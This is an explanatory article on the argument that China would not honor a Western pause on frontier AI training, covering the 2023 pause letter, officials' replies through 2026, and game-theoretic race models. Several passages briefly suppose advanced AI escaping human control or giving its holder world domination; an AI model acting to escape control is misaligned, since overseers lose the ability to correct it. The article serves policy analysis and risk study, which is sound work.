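# The objection that China would not honor a Western pause on frontier AI training

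## What did the 2023 letter ask for, and who answered with China?

The objection that China would not honor a Western pause is an argument against proposals to stop or slow the training of the most capable AI models. Proponents expect Chinese developers to continue while American and allied developers stop, leaving China ahead in a technology with large economic and military uses. Some add that China might promise to stop and then cheat. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked AI laboratories for a six-month halt. The objection became common as a reply to the letter in the spring of 2023. Senior US officials were still making it in September 2026, by then against the heads of several leading AI companies, who had themselves called for slowing down.

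### What there is to pause

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does well on a huge body of examples. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model, and it usually takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when the US company OpenAI released it in March 2023, but newer models have long since surpassed it. OpenAI, Meta and regulators were already using "frontier AI" in 2023 for the largest and potentially riskiest models, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*.

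Compute is computing power, which can be counted in chips of a stated type or in arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations). The total FLOP for a training run is the number of chips, times the operations each chip can perform per second, times the share of that speed it reaches in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. For example, ten thousand chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second and working at 40 percent of that rate for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

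Proposals for a pause usually set their limit in compute, in large part because anyone who knows the planned hardware can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, whereas nobody can test how capable a model is until it exists. Outsiders can also look for the chips and for the buildings and large amounts of electricity they need. Compute tracks capability fairly well, too. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run "a good proxy for how powerful it is", and suggested that a pause could cover runs above some threshold.

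The word "currently" in that sentence matters because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold lets through stronger models as time passes. A limit on compute would also miss smaller models that could be dangerous. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Garver (2023), in *Call for Pause in AI Development May Fall on Deaf Ears*, that much smaller models could help someone develop dangerous pathogens.

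### The text of the letter

The letter, dated March 22, 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" immediately and for "at least 6 months". The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The letter gave no number for that threshold. OpenAI had not published how much compute GPT-4 took, so a laboratory that wanted to comply would have had to guess. The pause would not have affected training below the threshold, the sale of existing products, or most AI research, and the institute described its call as addressed to "a very small pool of actors". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new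 systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months is a short time to meet that standard, which may be why the letter said "at least".

The letter also asked that the pause be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. It did not name the key actors, specify which governments should act or describe a method of verification. The closest it came to a method was a separate recommendation that regulators track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power.

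The body of the letter does not mention China. The only connection is in the list of signatories, which includes Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and lead drafter of the Beijing AI Principles. Whether the letter asked for a pause in China too depends on what "all key actors" meant. If the phrase included Chinese laboratories, the letter was asking for a mutual pause, binding China and the West on the same terms, and a refusal by China would have meant that the letter's own condition had not been met. If it meant only the handful of companies then able to train something beyond GPT-4, the letter was in practice asking for a unilateral pause by US and allied developers, whatever China did. The text supports either reading, but most of the critics who brought up China assumed the second.

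The organizers anticipated the worry in general terms in their FAQ, published on March 31, which includes the question of whether a pause would "allow other countries to catch up". They replied that the pause concerned only frontier runs by the largest developers, that nobody "wins" by building systems that may prove uncontrollable, and that six months was too short for others to catch up. Again they did not name China, and they did not estimate how far behind anyone was. Their reply works only if the pause ends on schedule, and elsewhere in the FAQ they conceded that the governance work they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They also did not address the fact that a developer still below GPT-4 could have fully complied with the letter while continuing to catch up until it reached that level.

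### Who raised China in spring 2023

The first replies naming China came within about a day of the letter's wide circulation. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) sorted the critics into five groups on March 30, one of which asked why the West should hand China an advantage. Meyer's example was Daniel Petre, a technology investor, who had asked readers of the Australian Financial Review to suppose the big American companies did stop: "do you really think the Chinese are going to stop? Or the Russians?" Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation at an industry-funded think tank, made the same case in a statement reported in Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate*. He wanted the United States and its allies to press on in all branches of AI research instead of "allowing China to gain an advantage".

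Castro also thought the danger overblown ("The sky is not falling"). On that view, a pause has no benefit anyway, and China is only one more reason against it. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, took the danger seriously but still opposed the pause. According to Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*, he said on April 6 that he was against it "because it will simply benefit China". In the same interview he said that concerns about AI might be understated, that large models showed behavior nobody understood, and that companies could fall into a race to the bottom in which "we rush to release without knowing what we're doing". He instead wanted to gather everyone quickly to discuss guardrails, with industry taking the lead because he expected a government response to be clumsy.

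The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published its answer the same day. Richards (2023), then a policy director there, wrote that it was "safe to assume" that countries outside the democratic camp would ignore a pause and "use it to obtain a strategic advantage". He cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, the recent release of ERNIE Bot by the Chinese search company Baidu, and a declaration of closer cooperation between Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. These are signs of ambition, but they are little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a request to stop, which nobody had made to it. ERNIE Bot was also a weak example, since according to Prakash its launch disappointed investors so badly that Baidu lost $3 billion in market value.

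Defense officials made the argument early and repeatedly. On March 30 Gen. Paul Nakasone, then the head of US Cyber Command, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that American forces held a "tenuous" advantage over China in AI that would weaken if private developers halted, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. Several more officials spoke on May 3 at a military technology conference in Baltimore. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quotes John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer: "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas." He also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, told reporters at the same event that "our adversaries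 will not be pausing", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Leaders*. Three weeks later Sherman warned another audience that a pause risked ceding the lead to China or Russia, C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023) reported.

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, went further than Sherman at the Baltimore conference by saying how soon the lead would be lost: "if we stopped for six months, we're going to lose that leadership." This contradicts the FAQ's claim that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. The two sides disagreed about how many months China trailed by, and neither gave a figure. Martell was also no enthusiast for generative AI. He described himself as "scared to death" of it, but he feared that people would trust unreliable systems and that adversaries would use them to sway opinion, and he distinguished this from the fear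 of machines escaping control.

Nearly all of these speakers said that China would not stop. Drexel made three separate points to Garver: Chinese companies and the Chinese government would be unlikely to agree to a pause; if they did agree, "they'd be unlikely to follow through"; and it would be very hard to verify whether they had. Only the second and third points concern China breaking an agreement, whereas Sherman, Schmidt and the Chamber were talking about a China that had not made one.

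Many critics objected without citing China, and most of their complaints would have stood even with a signed and verified Chinese commitment to pause. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, found the letter "dripping with #AIHype". The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected, in Meyer's summary, that it focused on speculative threats and proposed nothing against present harms such as misinformation and leaks of personal data. Tim Hwang, who ran the regulatory-data company FiscalNote, thought the concerns valid but saw an arms race worth tens of billions of dollars and considered it impractical to tell an entire industry "to stop making money". Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, argued that only governments could enforce a moratorium and that it would be "awful innovation policy" for them to try. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent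 company, Alphabet, said he preferred regulation and would not comply.

The China argument met some early pushback. On April 11, Meyer (2023) answered Schmidt in *China's strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots* by pointing to draft rules that Beijing had just announced for its own developers.

### From the pause to regulation in general

No laboratory paused. Six months later, Axios found the work "still charging ahead", and Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. He blamed a "race to the bottom" among them, a phrase Schmidt had used to argue against the pause. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed other gains, including more than 30,000 signatures, a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency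 meetings at the White House. The organizers had also begun to mention China by name. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role in Britain's planned November AI safety summit, and cited China's approval process for chatbots as proof that a government can slow the release of AI when it wants to.

Three years later, industry and critics had shifted their positions considerably, but the reply about China had hardly changed. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly agreed. Altman wrote of "pacing", meaning slower gains in capability without a full stop. The day after the essay appeared, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump answered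 that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He said some guardrails were possible but named none, and he suggested that winning would itself help with the risks.

By Monday Trump was calling the risks a hoax. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he posted about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said "the only one that is happy about it is China". Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) adds that Trump argued any slowdown would squander the American lead. Castro had also combined a denial of the danger with an appeal to China in 2023, though much less stridently. Russia, which several 2023 speakers had named alongside China, had dropped out of the argument.

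Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, used the same reply against AI regulation in general. Asked about regulation on CNN on September 13, he said that "China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). The China argument is weaker against regulation than against a pause, because a rule on audits or disclosure need not stop any training runs. Two days later he returned to the narrower claim, ruling out a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" and calling for independent auditors and transparency (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*).

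Johnson also said of the companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." A voluntary slowdown by every leading American laboratory would lose as much ground to China as one that Congress imposed. If Johnson could accept a voluntary slowdown, part of his objection must have been to government compulsion rather than to losing the lead. He also did not dismiss Chinese promises. He rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI but expected Trump and Xi, who were due to meet that month, to "make commitments to one another".

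Before Amodei's essay appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at an event on September 8 that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away in AI (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). After the essay, he added that AI laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China remained important, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that relays a Reuters report. A week later he told the companies that government could not "absolve you of responsibility", a line quoted in the headline of *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). On this view, the threat of liability is supposed to make developers careful while competition continues to set the pace.

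Among the company heads, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government for help with international coordination. Amodei conceded more to the objection and, according to Qi, told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down.

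## What does the objection assume, and when does it follow?

The objection contains three claims about China. The first is that China would refuse to join a pause. The second is that it would join and then cheat by secretly training above the agreed level. The third, and least common, is that China would gain even if it joined and complied, because a pause holds back the leader more than anyone else. People often mix these claims within a sentence, but each needs a different answer, and not all of them apply to the same kind of pause.

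### Refusal, cheating and honest gain

A unilateral Western pause would go ahead whether or not China joined, and China would have no promise to break. The objection then depends on how much Chinese developers would gain on Western ones during the pause, and what they could do with those gains.

If China refuses a mutual pause, the pause never begins. The West loses some time in negotiation but does not fall behind, as long as its developers keep training until China signs. So refusal is a reason to expect the proposal to fail, but hardly a reason against making it. Cheating is more serious, because a mutual pause that China secretly broke would have the same effect as a unilateral Western one. How likely China is to cheat depends largely on whether anyone could detect a secret training run.

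Under both kinds of pause, a follower can gain ground on the leader without cheating. Any fixed ceiling, such as the one proposed in the 2023 letter, lets the follower keep training until it reaches the leader's level, so the two sides restart from roughly the same place when the pause ends. How much this matters depends on the size of the capability gap between them when the pause begins.

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, satirizes the failure to distinguish these claims. A supporter proposes that America negotiate a bilateral pause with China, and an opponent answers that a unilateral pause would let China dominate the world. The supporter asks whether the real worry is that China would not agree or that it would not stick to an agreement, and offers an answer to each. The opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause until someone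 cuts the microphone. "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" the supporter says, and quotes the activist group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, all of whom ask for a pause that includes China.

The dialogue is a caricature by someone who sympathizes with the supporter, though most of the 2023 critics did make the opponent's assumption. It also leaves out honest gain, which a supporter cannot answer by pointing out that the pause is mutual. The dispute continues even when a proposal takes China into account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", but Leavy (2026) objected within days in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

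### The premises

Stated in full, the argument against a unilateral pause needs something like these premises:

1. If American and allied developers stop training frontier models, Chinese developers will carry on.
2. Chinese developers will then take the lead, and the West will not be able to win it back in time.
3. A lead in AI gives its holder large and lasting power over those behind.
4. That power would do grave harm in the hands of the Chinese government.
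5. The expected harm from losing the lead is greater than the expected harm from the risk that the pause would reduce.
6. No other policy would reduce that risk at a smaller cost to the lead.

The objection's conclusion is that the West should not pause. To argue against a mutual pause, its proponents have to replace the premise that China would not honor a Western pause with the claim that China would either cheat undetected or catch up within the rules.

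The opening premise gets less scrutiny than one might expect. DMMF, a user of an online forum for effective altruists, complained that people repeat "If we don't build AGI, then China will" without defending it, and cited China's trouble obtaining chips and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the ruling party as reasons for doubt. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people at most or all mental work.) One reply was that China very likely would not build AGI within a year but probably would within a century. Another was that leaders who see a narrow window of opportunity are the most dangerous, so Chinese weakness would not be reassuring.

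The comparison of harms in the fifth premise usually goes unstated. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the view that a country should race: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it brings dominance, national security depends on who gets that dominance, and some rival is racing or soon will be. None of the four compares the danger of racing with the danger of losing. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist cited in the paper, asserts that losing is the greater danger without arguing for it: "The single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance".

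Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary does not need to show that a pause's benefit to China would outweigh it. This applies to Castro in 2023 and Trump in 2026. Schmidt took the danger seriously, so he did need to show this, but he did not try.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example of such a comparison. In it, the United States is about to build artificial superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, and thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad. Building therefore carries a 10 percent chance of the worst result and holding back a 20 percent chance, so it builds. If building carried the 20 percent chance and holding back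 the 10 percent chance, it would hold back, even with the same opinion of the Chinese government.

The comparison also depends on how much danger a pause would remove. Amodei thinks slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models behave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a general form of this argument, that safety researchers need advanced models to study and may eventually need them to do the research. If that is right, an early pause gives up some of the West's lead for little gain in safety. Amodei now believes an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. On his account, the objection was therefore stronger against the original letter than it is against a slowdown in 2026.

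### A worked example

An example from game theory shows how these premises interact. Suppose two governments each decide whether to race or pause without knowing the other's decision. As an illustration, each values winning the race at 100, a mutual pause at 70, coming second at 20, and a catastrophe at 0, whoever causes it.

Let p1 be the probability of catastrophe if one side races and p2 the probability if both do. A government that races alone gets 100 unless there is a catastrophe, so it can expect 100 × (1 − p1). Its paused rival can expect 20 × (1 − p1). If both race and each has an even chance of winning, each can expect the average of 100 and 20, reduced by the larger risk, or 60 × (1 − p2). The table gives one government's expected value for three pairs of risks.

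| p1 and p2 | Race while the rival pauses | Both pause | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 90 | 70 | 48 | 18 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 60 | 70 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.4 and 0.85 | 60 | 70 | 9 | 12 |

At risks of 0.1 and 0.2, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 90 rather than 70 if the rival pauses, and 48 rather than 18 if the rival races. Both governments therefore race and get 48 each, although both would prefer the 70 they would each get from a mutual pause. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side has a reason to cheat on any agreement, even if it is sure the other will comply.

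At 0.4 and 0.6, a government that trusts its rival to pause does better by pausing too, since 70 beats 60. If it expects the rival to race, it should race, since 24 beats 12. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 55 percent likely to pause.

If the chance of catastrophe is 0.4 with one racer and 0.85 with two, pausing is best whatever the rival does. Even when the rival races, a government has an expected payoff of 12 if it pauses and only 9 if it races too, because a second racer makes catastrophe more likely.

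The same formulas give the boundaries between these cases. Racing against a paused rival is the better choice when 100 × (1 − p1) is more than 70, which happens when p1 is below 0.3. Racing against a racing rival is the better choice when 60 × (1 − p2) is more than 20 × (1 − p1), which happens when p2 is below (2 + p1)/3. If p1 is 0.4, that limit is 0.8. A unilateral pause therefore makes sense only if a second racer would raise an already large risk to an extreme one. If each racer added an independent risk of catastrophe, that risk would have to exceed two-thirds for a unilateral pause to be the better choice.

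In this example, the objection defeats a unilateral pause across most of the plausible range, including many cases in which racing is very dangerous. China would still be racing, so the pause would remove only the danger that a second racer adds. Whether the objection defeats a mutual pause depends much more on the risk. If the risk from one country racing alone is below 30 percent, both China and the United States have a motive to cheat. Above that, neither does, and the remaining problem is whether each can be confident enough that the other will comply.

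A similar switch appears in two published models. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organization RAND, models two countries choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. Whoever reaches AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, each loses c because of the added danger. Accelerating alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint is stable once it exists. For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the switch comes when c is 24.

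The model's baseline is slower development, so it fits pacing better than a full stop. In the model, restraint is never the better choice against an accelerating rival, because a second accelerating country adds no further danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates the level of risk at which the race becomes an assurance game from the ratio of how bad catastrophe is to how good winning is, with a mutual pause counted as zero. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent risk is enough. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 percent is enough. A commenter replied that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, given what a superintelligence could do for its owner, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent.

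Among other simplifications, the example assumes that both governments agree about the risks. If one puts them at 0.1 and 0.2 and the other at 0.4 and 0.6, the first races regardless and the second, expecting this, races too. One skeptical government is therefore enough to prevent a mutual pause. In September 2026 the American president called the risks a hoax, although people who make the objection usually assume that the skeptical government would be China's.

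The risks are also assumed to be fixed, no matter who is racing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and says that the danger depends heavily on how developers build it. Careful developers might therefore lower the risk without pausing. If Western developers are more careful than Chinese ones, as Amodei believes, a unilateral pause would leave only the more dangerous developers racing.

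The model also assumes that each government decides only once. Abraham and colleagues extend it to a series of rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Countries can then deter each other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. The threat works best while AGI is unlikely to arrive in the current round and mutual restraint brings better returns in the meantime than mutual racing. It becomes less effective as AGI gets closer, which suggests that an agreement would be easier to sustain early on. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI, such as misuse and proliferation, and finds that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

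In reality, governments can also slow down without stopping, and they do not fully control the companies or investors whose private rewards may favor racing. Finally, the example assigns 70 to a mutual pause regardless of how well researchers use the time or who is ahead when it ends. It therefore leaves out honest gain. Including it would require giving the leader less than 70 and the follower more.

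### What a decisive strategic advantage changes

Much of the argument depends on the value of 20 for second place. Most technologies do not ruin the countries that get them second. People who expect AI to be different usually have in mind a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough "to achieve complete world domination", in the definition quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. On this view, AI that can do AI research would help build its successors faster, so a small lead would grow. Whoever led could automate most work and turn economic and technical superiority into military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay series popularized the idea, wrote that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind".

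Katzke and Futerman point out that the winner of an AI race could dominate its rivals only if two conditions held. Its military capability would have to jump suddenly, because otherwise rivals could keep pace or intervene before the jump was complete. The jump would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still threaten a nuclear strike has not been dominated. If either condition fails, coming second is much less frightening, and the loser may have time to catch up.

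Suppose a government believes in such an advantage and thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as catastrophe. The value of second place in the example then falls from 20 to 0, so pausing alone is worth nothing. Racing while China also races is worth 50 × (1 − p2), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain, so no level of risk would persuade that government to pause alone.

Under a mutual pause, a government whose rival is complying gets 70 if it keeps the pause and 100 × (1 − p1) if it breaks it. Neither payoff depends on the value of second place, so fear of losing gives nobody a reason to break a pause that the other side is keeping, as the August 2026 post also notes. But that fear does raise the confidence each side needs that the other will comply. At risks of 0.4 and 0.6, a government must be about 55 percent sure that its rival will comply when second place is worth 20, and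 67 percent sure when it is worth 0. If it would rather see catastrophe than Chinese dominance and puts second place at −100, it must be 86 percent sure.

The hope of winning has a different effect, because a decisive advantage also raises the value of winning. If winning is worth 200 instead of 100, racing alone at a risk of 0.4 is worth 120, well above the 70 from a mutual pause, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. A country that wants dominance is therefore harder to hold to a pause than one that only fears being dominated, and anyone who argues that China would cheat needs to say which of these describes China.

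How bad it would be to come second is partly a moral question. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk ending mankind. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander suggests that ordinary fears about a bad ruler may not apply to one with superintelligence, who would have no revolt to fear and so little reason to put anyone in a camp. But people under such a ruler would depend entirely on the ruler's goodwill, which is what worries people who fear a decisive advantage.

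### Leaders, followers and what they know about each other

The example gives both sides an equal chance of winning, but nearly everyone in the dispute believes the United States is ahead. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue says this helps, because the Chinese are "losing the race, so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) supports the opposite conclusion.

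In their model, a country that races moves faster but has a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Suppose the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning when both sides behave alike, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The follower then gains much more from racing than the leader does. By their formulas, racing against a paused rival raises the follower's chance of winning from 10 to about 33 percent, but the leader's only from 90 to about 98 percent.

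With these numbers, the leader does better to pause, even if the follower races, once it considers loss of control about as bad as winning is good. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until it considers loss of control about 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the follower races, an outcome called "Subversion" in the paper. This is nearly what the objection predicts, except that the leader expects the follower to race and still prefers to pause. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, so they had no obvious motive to find a case that suits the letter's critics.

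Alexander's argument may still be right about some agreements. The model's pause preserves the capability gap, but a common ceiling would let a follower catch up, and a follower that expects to lose might be glad to sign one. However, American critics worry about the same thing that would attract China, which is that it could catch up without cheating. Roussel and colleagues also find that the pressure to race is strongest near parity. With the same settings but equal chances of winning, neither side would pause against a racing rival unless it considered loss of control almost nine times as bad as winning is good. A pause that erased the American lead could therefore end with both sides near parity, under the most pressure to race.

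Their main conclusion is the more hopeful one that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and is more likely to as governments take the danger more seriously. Their evidence that governments are doing so is largely open letters, American polls and the safety institutes that governments began to set up in November 2023. Little of it concerns how China's leaders see the risk.

A much older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), focuses on what the racers know. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Teams also differ in "enmity", which measures how much they mind a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

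One would expect better information to help. In most of their cases it does harm, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. For two teams whose capability can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 33% |
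| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

In both columns, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At the lower enmity, sharing everything is slightly safer than each team knowing only about itself, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues note for cases where enmity is low and skill counts for little. When everything is public, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a larger lead can therefore be more cautious, and proposals to slow down by no more than the American lead rely on the same reasoning. The formula also implies that presenting a Chinese victory as equivalent to disaster leads the front-runner to take more risk, by raising enmity.

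The teams in this model cannot make agreements, so they use information about each other only to decide how hard to race. In an assurance game, a country can stop once it knows its rival has stopped. The model therefore doesn't imply that inspections under a mutual pause would do harm.

### Replies to the objection

Some critics deny that AI development is the kind of race the objection assumes. Before the 2023 letter, Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, noted in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who fear a machine that could take over the world can try to prevent it from being built, instead of trying to build a safer one first. In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace argued that one side can always get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, whereas with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself". Grace compared the parties to a crowd on thin ice with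 riches on the far shore. They could all cross safely by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint less carefully.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions might play chess at an event that gives prizes only for checkers. Similarly, American and Chinese companies are racing, but that does not show that racing serves them. Grace compares the race to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

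Grace's argument is a good answer to anyone who infers from the speed of Chinese development that China could never want to stop. It is a weaker answer to the objection itself, because in an assurance game a mistaken racer does as much damage as a rational one. If Bob is already sprinting, the others cannot keep the ice from breaking by walking, and whether they should run depends on how much their extra weight adds to the danger. Grace's Time essay lists that question among those that matter, along with how much safer it is to go slowly and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. The result of the worked example depends on these quantities. Grace's argument gives reason to doubt the low-risk numbers in the example's top row, but it does not establish the extreme ones in the bottom row.

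Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival would regard an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be equally dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The few people in charge of it could also overpower their own government, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. All three dangers grow as the advantage becomes more decisive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma and that mutual restraint is in both countries' interest.

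*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. This danger also means that a bigger American lead may not always be safer, since Beijing could see an overwhelming lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out.

Defenders of the objection have answers to this. Many people who worry about China fear an ordinary economic and military advantage, which an argument that assumes superintelligence does not address. Aschenbrenner, who does assume superintelligence, doubts that any treaty would hold, because the incentive to break out and gain a decisive lead would be too strong. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments whom the August 2026 post quotes at length, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb without using it, and if it does use it, its rival can strike back.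 With superintelligence, Ash argues, "Making it and “firing” it are the same action", so a country that kept the agreement would have nothing to retaliate with.

Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. That does not follow, because the threshold depends on how bad catastrophe is compared with winning, and in the worked example it is 30 percent. But Ash is right about the harm of misplaced trust. Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be "far from perfect", because each side needs less confidence as mutual racing becomes worse relative to mutual restraint. In the worked example, this is true if racing becomes worse because it is more dangerous. The required confidence is 55 percent at a risk of 0.6 and 12 percent at a risk of 0.8. If racing becomes worse because losing becomes worse, the required confidence rises. A belief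 in decisive strategic advantage has both effects, and Katzke and Futerman emphasize only the favorable one.

They also concede that in a trust dilemma, the best response to a rival that is certainly racing is to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing too, accept that it may be warranted in that case, but they think such certainty is implausible and add that each country can influence what the other does. All four authors argue for a mutual agreement, and none of them offers much support for a unilateral pause.

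*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what it would mean for China to lead: in which capabilities, by how much and for how long. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, better cyber defenses or wider use of AI in its factories. In Bauschard's view, a lead is dangerous when a specific gap changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it attack weapons systems in ways the defender cannot detect or repair. A higher leaderboard rank does not by itself provide such an ability. Leavy's article describes two ways for a country to win, which are reaching superintelligence first and supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on, and says that China already leads in the second. Losing that second contest would reduce American influence and sales, but it is hard to see how it would bring the military domination that makes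 the objection so urgent.

The usual answer is that a lead in general capability would produce leads in all the specific ones, because a sufficiently capable AI could design the drones and find the weaknesses in the software. The argument then depends again on whether AI would improve fast enough to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. If it would, Bauschard's distinctions lose most of their importance, but with slower improvement they hold, and a temporary Chinese lead looks more like a serious competitive setback than a permanent defeat.

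Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by saying that AI might escape human control when he discusses safety, but treating it as an obedient tool when he discusses China. The passage Bauschard quotes does not support this. In it, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk misaligned AI, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily. These are the two cases distinguished by p1 in the worked example. Amodei can consistently fear both, though he still has to say how likely each one is. Bauschard agrees with him about a unilateral halt, writing that the United States "cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues".

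## How far behind is China, and how much would a pause close the gap?

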